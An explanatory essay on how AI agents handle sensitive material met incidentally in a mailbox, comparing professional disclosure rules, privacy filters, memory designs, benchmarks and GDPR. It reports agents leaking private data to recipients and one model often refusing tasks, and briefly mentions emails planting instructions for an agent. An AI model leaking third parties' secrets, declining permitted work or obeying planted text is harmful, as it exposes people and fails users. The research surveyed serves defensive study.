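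In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, a professional body, recommended that laboratories doing this kind of sequencing look for harmful variants in 56 genes, whatever the reason for the test. The laboratory would report any it found to the doctor who ordered the test, who would discuss them with the patient. The college chose conditions that doctors can do something about, so it left out Huntington's disease, which nobody can yet prevent. Under the original recommendation, patients could avoid these extra results only by refusing sequencing altogether. Critics objected that people have a right not to know, and in 2014 the college agreed that patients should be able to opt out. Its list has since grown to more than 80 genes. The college calls these results "secondary findings" because laboratories now look for them on purpose.

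The medical duty to tell is narrower when a finding exposes someone else's secret. Genetic testing of a child and both parents can reveal that the man raising the child is not the biological father. In 2015 the American Society of Human Genetics advised that clinicians should generally not disclose this unless a clear medical benefit outweighs the potential harm.

Ruth's mailbox could contain both kinds of finding. If the agent finds an unopened letter asking Ruth to call her doctor urgently about a scan, it should probably tell her, even though she only asked for an invoice. Daniel's diagnosis is different because he and Ruth already know about it.

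### The rules side by side

| | Lawyers | The NSA | Clinical geneticists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told? | The sender | Usually not the person concerned; overseers in some cases | The patient, through the doctor who ordered the test |
| May the finder read on? | Yes under the model rule; in California, only far enough to see that the document is protected | Yes, far enough to judge whether the message is relevant or shows a crime | Yes, and the laboratory should check the listed genes |
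| What are the exceptions? | A judge may reject the claim of privilege | Intelligence, crime, threats to life or property, security flaws, litigation | The patient may opt out |
| Who checks? | The sender, the court and professional disciplinary bodies | The Justice Department, inspectors general, the intelligence director's office and a special court | Professional bodies and laboratory accreditors; courts if a patient sues |

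The first row varies mostly with who could do something useful with the information. The printing firm can claim privilege and the patient can get treatment, whereas telling the arms dealer's cousin would reveal the surveillance. Daniel might well want to know that software has read his email, but if the agent wrote to him, it would be sending mail that Ruth never asked for, possibly from her account.

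California's rule on reading further suits the mailbox best. The agent needs to read only enough of Daniel's email to see that it isn't an invoice. The NSA's broader permission makes sense for an agency whose job is to look for threats, but Ruth didn't hire the agent to investigate people. If an assistant searched every personal message for signs of crime before discarding it, it would examine people like Daniel much more closely than it needs to in order to find an invoice.

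An assistant compares worst in the last row. The printing firm's lawyer has a strong interest in catching misuse of the memo, and a judge can punish it. Daniel has a similar interest but doesn't know there is anything to check.

### Where software differs from a person

Nobody can make lawyers unread a secret, so the rules for them focus on what they do with it. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi* (2007), California's supreme court upheld the removal of lawyers and experts from a case after they had used the other side's confidential notes. If no saved note or other copy carries over, starting the assistant in a fresh session without Daniel's message is like replacing the lawyer, and it takes almost no effort.

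On the other hand, software copies information more exactly than people do. Ruth's lawyer might remember the memo's admission of overcharging but forget the exact words, while an agent can pass the whole text to another tool in a moment. Even organisations with formal recall procedures find it hard to get copies back. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that in early 2025 US intelligence officials were still investigating whether information from recalled reports remained in systems used mainly for other purposes.

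Assistants also come across far more incidental material than people do. A lawyer who receives a stray memo twice a year can phone the sender each time, but an agent that works through mailboxes all day would send so many notices that people would stop reading them. Even at the 0.9% error rate in the FBI's audits, a service that made a million decisions a day about incidental material would make 9,000 mistakes daily.

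The NSA procedures help answer the objection that nobody has really read Daniel's message if only software has. Under these procedures, software that labels or organises messages is only "processing" them, but software that produces information from them and uses it for intelligence analysis has gone beyond processing, even if no person looks. By that standard, an agent that skims Daniel's email while looking for an invoice is doing something close to processing. An assistant that draws on his diagnosis to recommend someone else for a project is using the diagnosis, whether or not Ruth finds out.

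## What should an agent do with sensitive material it meets during a task?

Ruth's agent can protect Daniel before anyone needs to delete anything, by not opening his message, keeping his news out of its notes and report, and saving nothing when the task ends. The earlier steps protect him best, but an agent that reads less will also miss things Ruth would want to know.

### Before the agent looks

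The simplest measure is to give the agent less access. Ruth could limit it to messages from the printing firm's address and let it search more widely only if that fails. This works when the user knows roughly where to look, but often she doesn't. For example, a bookkeeper may have forwarded the invoice from another address.

If the agent needs broad access, software can still hide parts of what it would see. Many agents send the whole state of the screen to a remote model, including notifications and background windows. In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that runs on the user's own device and decides what leaves it. The filter works on the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, headings and text on a screen, which exists mainly to serve assistive software. A specially trained model gives each element two scores from 0 to 10. The sensitivity score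 estimates how risky it would be to disclose the element, whatever the task. The necessity score estimates how much the current task depends on it. Fixed thresholds then settle what happens:

- If necessity is below 1, the filter removes the element.
- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5, the filter replaces the content with a placeholder. The agent can tell that there is a password box, for example, without seeing the password.
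- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is below 5, the element goes through unchanged.

Training penalizes mistakes most where they would do the most harm. It weights each error in the necessity score by 1 + λ × (s/10) × (1 − n/10), where s is the element's true sensitivity, n is its true necessity, and λ is a number the developers choose. For a login code that the task doesn't need (s = 10, n = 0), the weight is 1 + λ. For an essential or harmless element, it is 1.

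Yu and colleagues tested the filter on 662 screen-task pairs, using shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages to which they had added login codes, password prompts and notifications. It kept 94.9% of the elements the tasks depended on and cut irrelevant sensitive content by about 90%. A version that used only the sensitivity score kept 4% of the necessary elements, because the things a task needs are often sensitive. One that used only the necessity score kept 94.5% but leaked twice as much as the full filter.

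AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues published in 2024, is an early form of the same idea. It limits the information an agent can reach to what the task requires, but Yu and colleagues class it as a tool designed mainly for conversations and other free text. Agents that work from screenshots need a different defence. *CAPED* (2026) describes one for phone agents. It automatically masks parts of the screenshot, depending on the task, and asks the user only if the agent needs a masked region.

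Daniel's email would be a hard case for any such filter, because the diagnosis is in the same message as the two lines about paper. If the filter treats the body of the email as a single element, the mention of printing costs could easily give it a necessity score of 1. If the filter also recognised the diagnosis as sensitive, it would replace the whole text with a placeholder. The agent would lose the lines about paper too, which wouldn't matter here.

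Software on Ruth's device still has to process the email to hide it, but Daniel's news never reaches the provider's servers, with their logs and backups. Yu and colleagues assume the device is secure. They also leave out attackers who plant text to manipulate the agent, and small disclosures that can add up over a long task.

### Whether to tell the user

If the message gets through and the agent reads it, the agent should use only what the task needs, which in this case is nothing. It still has to decide whether to mention what it saw.

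*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model. It says that if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked to fix, it should point them out, since the user presumably wants the whole program to work, but it need not fix them. An agent working in a mailbox could likewise tell Ruth about something she would want to know and leave any action to her.

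Daniel's news doesn't qualify because Ruth already has it. If his message were unread, the agent could tell her that she has an unread message from Daniel without repeating its contents. Pointing to a message is usually better than summarising it, since Ruth may be sharing her screen and a summary creates another derived record. The agent still shouldn't mislead her. If she asks which messages it opened, it should include Daniel's.

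### When the agent writes to memory

The obvious default is for an agent not to keep sensitive material that is incidental to its task. Researchers have also built systems that keep a disguised version of private details, and others that let memories expire.

*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits a memory between the user's device and the cloud. If Ruth tells her assistant that her blood pressure was 150 over 95 this morning, part of that memory is kept on her device and the rest in the cloud.

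1. On her device, a small model finds the private phrase and labels it with a type and a level of sensitivity. Software replaces the phrase with a placeholder that names the type, such as BLOOD_PRESSURE_1, and stores the real value in a local database.
2. The cloud model receives the message with the placeholder in it, answers, and saves any notes in that form.
3. When the answer comes back, the device looks up the placeholder and restores the original. Ruth sees an ordinary reply.

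The system sorts information into four levels of sensitivity. The lowest covers tastes and habits, which the system does not mask. The second covers details that identify someone, and the third covers information that could do serious harm, such as diagnoses and bank records. The highest covers passwords and anything else a thief could use immediately. Users choose the level at which masking starts.

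Chen and colleagues tried this with three existing memory systems. They generated conversations for invented users and then asked questions that the systems had to answer from memory. With masking of everything above the lowest level, the systems answered this share correctly:

| Memory system | No masking | Private details blacked out | Numbered blanks | Placeholders that name the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
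| LangMem | 65.4% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 26.8% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 21.6% | 33.9% | 37.9% |

On a second set of conversations, the typed placeholders lowered scores by at most 1.6 percentage points. The label evidently contains most of the information a memory system needs to find the right note. But the result depends heavily on the model that picks out the private phrases. When GPT-5.2 replaced the specially trained model, Mem0's score fell to 32%.

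A typed placeholder would protect Daniel much less than it would protect Ruth. A thief who broke into the cloud would learn only that one of Ruth's colleagues has a medical condition. But when Ruth drafts the holiday rota, the cloud model would still read that PERSON_1 is ill, and her device would put Daniel's name back into whatever the model wrote. The method hides secrets from the provider and from thieves, but it doesn't stop the assistant from using a secret in the wrong place.

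The example policies that Chen and colleagues publish alongside the system are stricter. They require that diagnoses stay out of general-purpose memory and that the raw text of emails not persist between sessions. Together, they would rule out the note about Daniel.

Expiry needs some way of deciding which memories go first. In *FSFM*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), researchers at China Mobile, borrow from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Their system gives each record a score:

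0.4 × quality + 0.3 × business value + 0.2 × timeliness + 0.1 × security

The system scores each record's quality and business value from 0 to 3. Its timeliness score decays as e^(−λt), where t is the time since the record was last used and λ is the decay rate, and increases with more frequent use. The security score is −2 for sensitive records and −10 for dangerous ones, such as hate speech. When the memory is more than 70% full, the system deletes the records with the lowest scores. Under separate rules, it deletes some records outright, for instance when a user asks.

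Gu and colleagues ran this on two collections of more than 430,000 records each, mostly from the company's own marketing and service assistant. The system deleted all the dangerous records but kept 54% of the sensitive ones in one collection and 53% in the other. It also lost about 29% of the records the researchers had classed as important and kept nearly all of the generic, low-quality ones, although the scoring is meant to do the opposite.

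The weights help explain why so many sensitive records survived. Sensitivity lowers a record's score by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points, while detail can raise it by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. A company could raise the penalty, but in a case like Daniel's, the timeliness term would still keep the note longer each time the assistant used his diagnosis in a draft. A fixed expiry date avoids this problem, and outright deletion suits accidental material better than any score, since nobody needs to work out how valuable the note is.

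### What developers tell their models

Askell and Carlsmith class emails, documents and search results as "conversational inputs". Claude should treat instructions in an email as information, not as commands. This helps protect Ruth from a message that tells her agent to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. Askell and Carlsmith also ask Claude to keep caring about people other than its "principals", those it acts for. Ruth is a principal and Daniel is not, so Claude doesn't take orders from him, but his wellbeing should still count.

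This guidance is about "humans in a conversation", which barely describes someone whose old email turns up in a search. The passage on conversational inputs covers how far to trust an input and whether to obey it, but not whether Claude may save a private fact it happens to find there.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, now addresses memory more directly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) reports one of the examples, in which a user asks ChatGPT to write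 to colleagues about changing a restaurant and ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy the user confided in another conversation.

This answer is right but easy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example is also about disclosing the user's own secret, so it doesn't settle whether an assistant should save a colleague's secret.

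Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI has changed "control and communicate side effects" from a fixed rule to one that users can override. A note about Daniel is arguably a side effect of looking for an invoice. If so, Ruth could waive a protection meant partly for him, and he would have no say.

Written guidance also describes how a developer wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When OpenAI tested several models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 against an earlier version of the Spec, the models complied 82% to 89% of the time.

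### A decision about Daniel's message

Suppose the agent first searches for messages from the printing firm's address and finds no invoice. It widens the search to "printing" and opens several messages, including Daniel's. It stops reading once it can tell that his message isn't a bill, as California's rule requires of a lawyer who opens a privileged document. In its working notes it writes "Re: printing costs, not an invoice". This is enough to keep the agent from opening the message again, and if the software later summarises the task, the summary won't include the diagnosis.

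When the agent finds the invoice, it sends only that document to the outside service that extracts amounts and due dates. It gives Ruth the invoice, the amount and the due date, and doesn't mention Daniel or save anything about him.

Saving the instruction "don't bring up Daniel's illness", even out of consideration, also saves the secret, and the software could show it to the model in every later conversation. Replacing the illness with a placeholder has the same problem, because it would still mark Daniel as someone with a medical condition.

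The model can control its notes, its report and what it writes to memory, but the application has to discard the text of the opened messages when the task ends. A log can record that the agent opened a particular message at 10:42 without copying the message's contents.

Ruth loses very little by this, because the email is still in her mailbox. If she asks next month when Daniel's treatment starts, the agent can search again, because that task requires the date.

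### If the message said something else

Suppose Daniel's email also gave the password for the printing firm's customer website. The agent shouldn't save it, repeat it or copy it into a log. Chen and colleagues propose policies that forbid all three and have the system immediately advise the user to replace the password. So the agent should tell Ruth which of her messages contains a password in plain text.

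If the invoice is behind that login, the agent should ask Ruth, because finding the password doesn't give it permission to use it. The masking that Yu and colleagues describe is useful here, because an agent can find the right box on the page while Ruth types the password herself. Payment pages need similar care. Chen and colleagues put a card's security code in the same top category as passwords, and recommend masking card numbers even if the user offers them.

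Now suppose the message reports that a former employee has threatened to come to the office on Friday with a knife. The agent should tell Ruth straight away, before it finishes looking for the invoice, and direct her to the message. It shouldn't contact the police or the former employee itself, because Ruth can judge much better whether the threat is serious, and a false alarm could harm an innocent person. It has no reason to save a note either, but it must leave the email where it is, as evidence. (If Ruth had made the threat herself, telling her would achieve nothing, and what the provider should then do is a much harder question.)

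The threat also shows a drawback of filtering. It is irrelevant to an invoice, so a perfect filter would have removed it before the agent saw it. A filter that let threats through would have to check all of Ruth's correspondence for them. It seems better to accept that a filtered agent will miss some warnings, and to require an agent that does see one to speak up.

Suppose Daniel, who approves print orders, writes that he will be away from next Tuesday for treatment. Ruth will need to know next week that he is away, but not why. The agent can ask, "Daniel is away from Tuesday. Shall I remind you to find someone else to approve the print order?" If she agrees, it should save the reminder without mentioning the treatment and delete it once the order has gone through. A calendar entry would be better, because Ruth would see it and could remove it herself, though anyone who shares her calendar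 would see it too.

### A fixed rule or the model's judgment

A provider could settle most of these cases in advance with a fixed rule, or leave them to the model's judgment. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment, which can adapt to situations nobody foresaw, where rules can go badly wrong. They acknowledge that judgment is harder to predict and evaluate, and that rules make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would be severe, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Passwords clearly meet the first condition, and an assistant hardly ever has a good reason to remember one it came across by accident.

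For other material, a lot depends on how the provider words the rule. "Save no health information" would block Ruth's own penicillin allergy, even if she wanted the assistant to know it, and would let through an email about Daniel's debts. A rule based on the information's source works better: save nothing from a message the agent opened unless the user agrees. But the agent then has to ask about next Tuesday, and it will lose some useful facts when it doesn't think to ask.

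A model with good judgment might save the reminder and leave out the illness without asking Ruth. But its mistakes would mostly harm Daniel, who can't know what it will decide, and it may decide differently the next time it reads the same email. It also has to reason about his illness to judge whether to save it, and that reasoning can end up in the working notes. A sender who wants something saved to Ruth's memory can also write a paragraph explaining why it is important. This may persuade a model that weighs reasons, whereas software that enforces a rule about sources will block the note regardless.

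Yu and colleagues offer a little evidence on this. They asked seven general-purpose models to score screen elements from written instructions, and applied the same measure of leakage. The models let through 19% to 31% of the irrelevant sensitive content, compared with 10% for the trained filter, and the largest model leaked the most. These were openly available models, most of them small enough to run locally, so the result is weak evidence about the best current assistants. The filter combines the two approaches by using a model to estimate the scores and fixed thresholds to act on them.

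Something similar would work for the mailbox, with a fixed rule for what the agent saves and judgment about when it speaks up. If the rule stops the agent from saving something useful, Ruth can usually search for it again, but if the agent wrongly saves Daniel's diagnosis, Daniel suffers and won't know to complain. Speaking up calls for judgment because a rule against it would keep Ruth from learning about the threat, and she wouldn't know to search for it.

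The case for the rule is weaker when the original doesn't last. A notification that appears on the screen for five seconds may leave nothing to search for later, so the agent could have the only copy. If the notification looks like something Ruth needs, the agent should ask her about it before the task ends.

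## Can assistants tell what is sensitive and out of place?

To leave Daniel's diagnosis out of its notes, an agent has to recognise that the diagnosis is sensitive and that it does not belong in a search for an invoice. The second judgment is harder, because the same fact can belong in one message and not in another. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving an assistant private information and a task, then checking what it writes.

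### Agents that can see several apps

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 invented scenarios. In each one, the agent gets an ordinary request, such as writing a status update for a colleague, and can see data in six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. It must include some items in its response and leave out others.

On average the agents included everything required in 68.8% of scenarios and leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9%. The averages hide huge differences:

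| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked something | Refused or deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 leaked little partly because it often declined the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most useful agent but also leaked the most. Opus 4.7 did most of the tasks and usually kept the private items out, so an agent can be useful without leaking much.

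These rates are a poor guide to how often agents leak in ordinary use. The scenarios came from a program that altered 28 hand-written requests, ran other agents on the variants, and favoured those in which an agent both finished the task and leaked. Goel and Gurevych therefore treat the results as a comparison between agents.

In the main test, the agents read the contents of the apps as text. The researchers also had two Claude models operate the apps themselves. Among the runs that produced a message or other output, Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of 14 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, the user wanted to send Nora a quick message with the remaining tasks, and Opus sent her all 12 items on the to-do list, including the vet and the plumber. In another, Sonnet put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a peer.

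Goel and Gurevych then tried three extra instructions on three of the models. The first was to read only what the task required and leave out neighbouring material. The second was a short checklist, which included whether each item was necessary and suited the recipient. The third was to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person, before writing. Among the runs in which the agents attempted the task, leakage fell from 51.7% to 19.0%, 15.8% and 16.2% respectively. The agents also completed more tasks.

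A separate filter, another language model that redacted each draft without access to the task, did much worse. It cut leakage across all runs from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of outputs that contained everything required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter could detect information that looked private but couldn't determine whether the recipient needed it. A filter that checks notes before an assistant saves them would have the same problem if it had no information about what the notes were for.

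### Memories that build up

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, studied assistants that already have a long list of saved notes. They invented ten people with about 147 facts each and paired them with around 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a financial adviser. Each model received all of a person's notes, in the format ChatGPT uses, and wrote the message.

The researchers had GPT-5 label whether each fact belonged in each message from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, ranging from those who guard their privacy closely to those who hardly care. They scored only the pairings of fact and message for which all three labels matched, so the benchmark counts fairly clear mistakes.

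The main score is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once where it shouldn't, over all the tasks and five attempts at each. This measure is demanding because the chance of revealing a fact grows with the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of revealing a fact in one attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 5% and five attempts, that is about 23%.

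GPT-4o did best, revealing 14.8% of the facts, but it included only 44% of what its messages needed. Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1% and included 58%. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. If Ruth checked only one message from an assistant like this, she would probably find nothing wrong.

The models often chose the right general subject but included too much. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14.3% of those the office didn't need. Some mistakes were stranger, such as telling an emergency room about a $3,500 bonus that an employer was withholding. When told to be more careful, GPT-5 leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed.

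In an experiment that bears directly on forgetting, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of useful facts in GPT-5's memory constant and gradually added facts that were inappropriate for the task. Violations rose steadily, while the messages became no more complete. The extra facts couldn't have helped, because the researchers chose them for being out of place. Some of them might have been useful in another task, but a note about Daniel's cancer is out of place in nearly everything Ruth will ask for.

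The people in this test are synthetic, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also reports that much of the released data is unlabeled, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

### Knowing that something is private and leaking it anyway

A model can leak information that it would recognise as sensitive if asked. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with PrivacyLens, an earlier collection of 493 cases in which an agent has gathered private information and must send a message or take some other final step. The model classified the information as sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked directly, but leaked it in 33.1% of cases when it had to act, even with a privacy reminder in its instructions. Its written reasoning was mostly about completing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

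PrivacyChecker reduces leakage by making the model consider privacy before it acts. The model first lists every flow of information the task would involve, using Nissenbaum's five parameters. It then decides whether to allow each flow, gives a brief reason, and writes a message containing only what it has approved. Leakage fell from 33.06% to 8.32% with GPT-4o and from 36.08% to 7.30% with DeepSeek-R1. The answers became slightly less helpful, with GPT-4o's average helpfulness score falling from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

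Writing the judgments down helped. GPT-4o leaked in 11.36% of cases when it judged the flows without stating its verdicts. It leaked in only 4.26% when the researchers gave it a correct list of flows, so much of the remaining problem was failing to describe the situation properly. The researchers also read the 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked. In 18, the model had found the sensitive flow but wrongly approved it, and in 11 it had rejected the flow but included the information anyway.

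If an agent is supposed to forget, the application needs to discard the list of flows with the rest of the working notes, because the list is a derived record that would mention Daniel's diagnosis.

### Agents at work

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 invented cases set in the workplace, as Ruth's mailbox is. In each case, an employee asks an agent to gather material and send it to someone. A typical case has four items the recipient needs and four the agent should hold back. The share of cases in which a model disclosed at least one sensitive item ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3.

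DeepSeek-R1's restraint is less impressive given that it passed on only 53% of what recipients needed, compared with 95% for Grok-3. Across models and types of recipient, violations tended to rise as more of the needed material was conveyed. The correlation was moderate (0.39), and GPT-4.1 was an exception, conveying about as much as Grok-3 with roughly half the violations.

Agents leaked more when they wrote to a superior than to a subordinate. Fu and colleagues looked more closely at Grok-3 and found it prone to disclosing personal data to peers and superiors, the very people Daniel didn't want to find out. Users can unintentionally make leaks more likely. When the person giving the task listed relevant sources for GPT-5 without first removing anything sensitive, its violation rate nearly doubled and it conveyed less of what the recipient needed.

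Extra instructions helped much less here than in Goel and Gurevych's test. A general request to withhold sensitive information lowered GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also lowered the share of needed material conveyed from 93% to 81%. One reason for the difference may be that GPT-5 was already conveying nearly all the needed material, whereas the agents in the other test were failing over a third of their tasks before the new instructions, so clearer directions could improve both scores at once. A provider shouldn't assume that a sentence in the prompt will fix the problem without also causing the assistant to leave out needed material.

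### Training models to judge context

Developers can train a model instead of instructing it, as Lan and colleagues did in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) explains the approach. A structured prompt first makes the model reason about whether each piece of information suits the situation. Reinforcement learning on a purpose-built set of synthetic examples then strengthens this reasoning by making the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well.

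Fu and colleagues tried the prompt alone on GPT-5. Its violation rate fell to 22.1%, about as far as with the general request, but it still conveyed 85% of the needed material. *It Takes Two* (2026) used a small open model to compare the full training with a newer method, in which the model acts as its own teacher, on CIMemories. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had revealed about 26% of the facts somewhere it shouldn't have, compared with about 21% for the model with Lan and colleagues' training and less than 5% for the model trained with the newer method. The comparison comes from the newer method's own developers, and it would be good to see someone else repeat it on a larger model. But it suggests that the high rates in CIMemories aren't a fixed limit of language models.

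Training can also make assistants worse at this. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be more helpful could start volunteering details from memory, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that makes its assistant more proactive would therefore need to rerun its privacy tests.

### Tests of what gets stored

All these tests measure what an assistant discloses. An assistant could save Daniel's diagnosis, never mention it, and get a perfect score. *PersistBench* (2026), whose subtitle is about when models should forget long-term memories, also starts with memories that are already stored.

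Microsoft's Recall comes closer to what we need, because its filter can stop something from being saved in the first place. Recall is a Windows feature that takes screenshots of what users are doing so that they can search them later. The filter is meant to keep out screens that show information such as passwords and card numbers. It is on by default and runs on the computer itself, according to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* describes an early trial in which the filter worked on two shopping sites but missed sensitive information elsewhere. Microsoft then made security changes, but the filter still failed in many cases in The Register's *Tested* (2025).

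PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* adds that in the later test the filter usually worked when a word such as "password" was on the screen. These were hands-on trials by journalists, so they don't give a reliable error rate, but they do suggest that the filter relied heavily on labels. The subject of Daniel's email, "Re: printing costs", would give such a filter little help.

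Filters can do much better on a narrow task. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes SP-Mem, a memory system that looks for private details before it saves a note and moves the exact values to a protected store. In synthetic conversations, it found 99.2% of the private details, and 96.5% of what it flagged was private. But it was looking for 37 predefined types of detail and didn't have to decide whether a detail was out of place, so it would treat a user's own medical details much as it treats a colleague's.

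*Personalize-then-Store* (2026) measures whether a system keeps useful facts for as long as it should, which rewards remembering. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) checked which of 83 personal facts five commercial assistants stored without being asked. The share ranged from 31.3% for Claude to 80.7% for ChatGPT, but the facts were all about the user. A test for Daniel's case would give an agent a mailbox full of other people's news, let it finish a task, and then inspect its memory. The closest studies don't quite do this. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of 180 sources, found that the direct evidence on protecting personal memory came from controlled set-ups.

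Even a good test of individual notes would miss some sensitive facts. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) examines those that emerge only when an agent combines records from several sessions. Suppose one note records that Daniel is away every third Tuesday, another that he has asked about sick pay, and a third that he needs a parking space near the hospital. A filter that checks each note separately could reasonably pass all three, even though together they suggest he might be having regular hospital treatment.

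### What a small error rate does to a mailbox

Suppose an agent comes across 1,000 items, including 20 sensitive ones that it should discard. A filter catches 95% of the sensitive items and wrongly discards 5% of the rest.

| | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sensitive items | 19 | 1 |
| 980 harmless items | 49 | 931 |

The filter keeps one secret and deletes 49 harmless items. Both error rates are 5%, but harmless items are so much more common that they make up 72% of the 68 deletions. If the agent asked Ruth to confirm each deletion, most of its questions would be pointless and she would soon start clicking "yes" without reading.

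This filter loses about 2.6 harmless items for each secret it removes, so it is worth using if keeping a secret does more than 2.6 times as much damage as losing a harmless item. It easily meets that condition in a mailbox, where losing an item does little damage because Ruth can search for the original again. If only 2 of the 1,000 items were sensitive, though, the filter would lose about 26 harmless items for each secret it removed. SP-Mem's published figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 0.4% of ordinary items. With 20 sensitive items in the thousand, a filter that accurate would lose about four harmless ones and usually miss no secrets. But nobody has shown that a filter can reach that accuracy when it has to judge what is out of place.

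If the assistant saves nothing from opened messages without Ruth's agreement, it doesn't have to recognize which details are sensitive or out of place. In the example, this rule would remove the last secret but also 931 more harmless notes, most of them about paper prices and meeting rooms. The same rule would be far too strict for things Ruth tells the assistant herself, because she usually wants it to remember them and may have no other copy. A filter makes more sense there, as long as she can see what it has discarded and correct it.

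## What does data-protection law require to be erased?

European law already comes close to requiring an agent to save nothing from Daniel's email. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers personal data, any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It therefore protects Daniel as well as Ruth. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A company that only follows a controller's instructions is a processor. For now, we assume that Ruth's employer supplies the agent and is the controller, because a private user's agent raises harder questions.

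### Duties that apply before anyone complains

Article 5 of the GDPR contains three relevant principles. One is purpose limitation, which bars a controller from collecting data for one purpose and then using them for an incompatible one. The agent opened Daniel's email to look for an invoice, so using his diagnosis in a holiday rota is a new purpose. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, including the context, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person, and all three count against the note.

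Data minimisation limits the controller to the data necessary for its purpose. Reading the first lines of Daniel's message is easy to defend, but copying his diagnosis into a memory file is not. Storage limitation requires the controller to stop keeping data in identifiable form once they are no longer necessary for that purpose, which here is when Ruth has her invoice.

If a company could count personalising the agent's help as a purpose, alongside dealing with the invoice, almost anything in the mailbox would be necessary for it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists purposes "set too broadly" among the new risks of AI agents. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a social network may not use all the personal data it has gathered for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data. The case was about advertising, but personalising an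 assistant's help has no natural end either.

Article 9 is stricter about health information and other special category data. It forbids processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, a need under employment law, or the person having obviously made the information public. Daniel didn't make his information public by telling one colleague in confidence. His employer may need some health information to manage his sick leave, but it doesn't need a note in Ruth's assistant for that.

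The Court of Justice reads Article 9 broadly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole batch unless an exception applies. An agent that loads fifty emails at once could break the rule if one of them contains a diagnosis. In 2022 the court had held that data are sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, notes about Daniel's regular absences and his parking space near the hospital could be health data even if none of them mentions cancer.

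Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. By default, a controller may process only the data needed for each purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it stores the data and who can see it. A memory feature that saves details from opened emails unless the user turns it off is therefore hard to justify, even if turning it off is easy.

### Access and erasure

Under Article 15, Daniel can ask a controller whether it holds data about him, get a copy, and learn why it has the data, where they came from and how long it plans to keep them. The controller normally has a month to answer. Derived records also count as personal data. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, so the agent's remark about Daniel's treatment is almost certainly his personal data.

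Article 17 of the GDPR gives Daniel a right to erasure on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, lists six in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Daniel could rely on at least two: the data are no longer necessary for their purpose, and the controller processed them unlawfully. He could also object to the processing, which would give him a third ground if the objection succeeded. The remaining grounds are withdrawn consent, a legal duty to erase, and data that an online service collected from a child based on consent.

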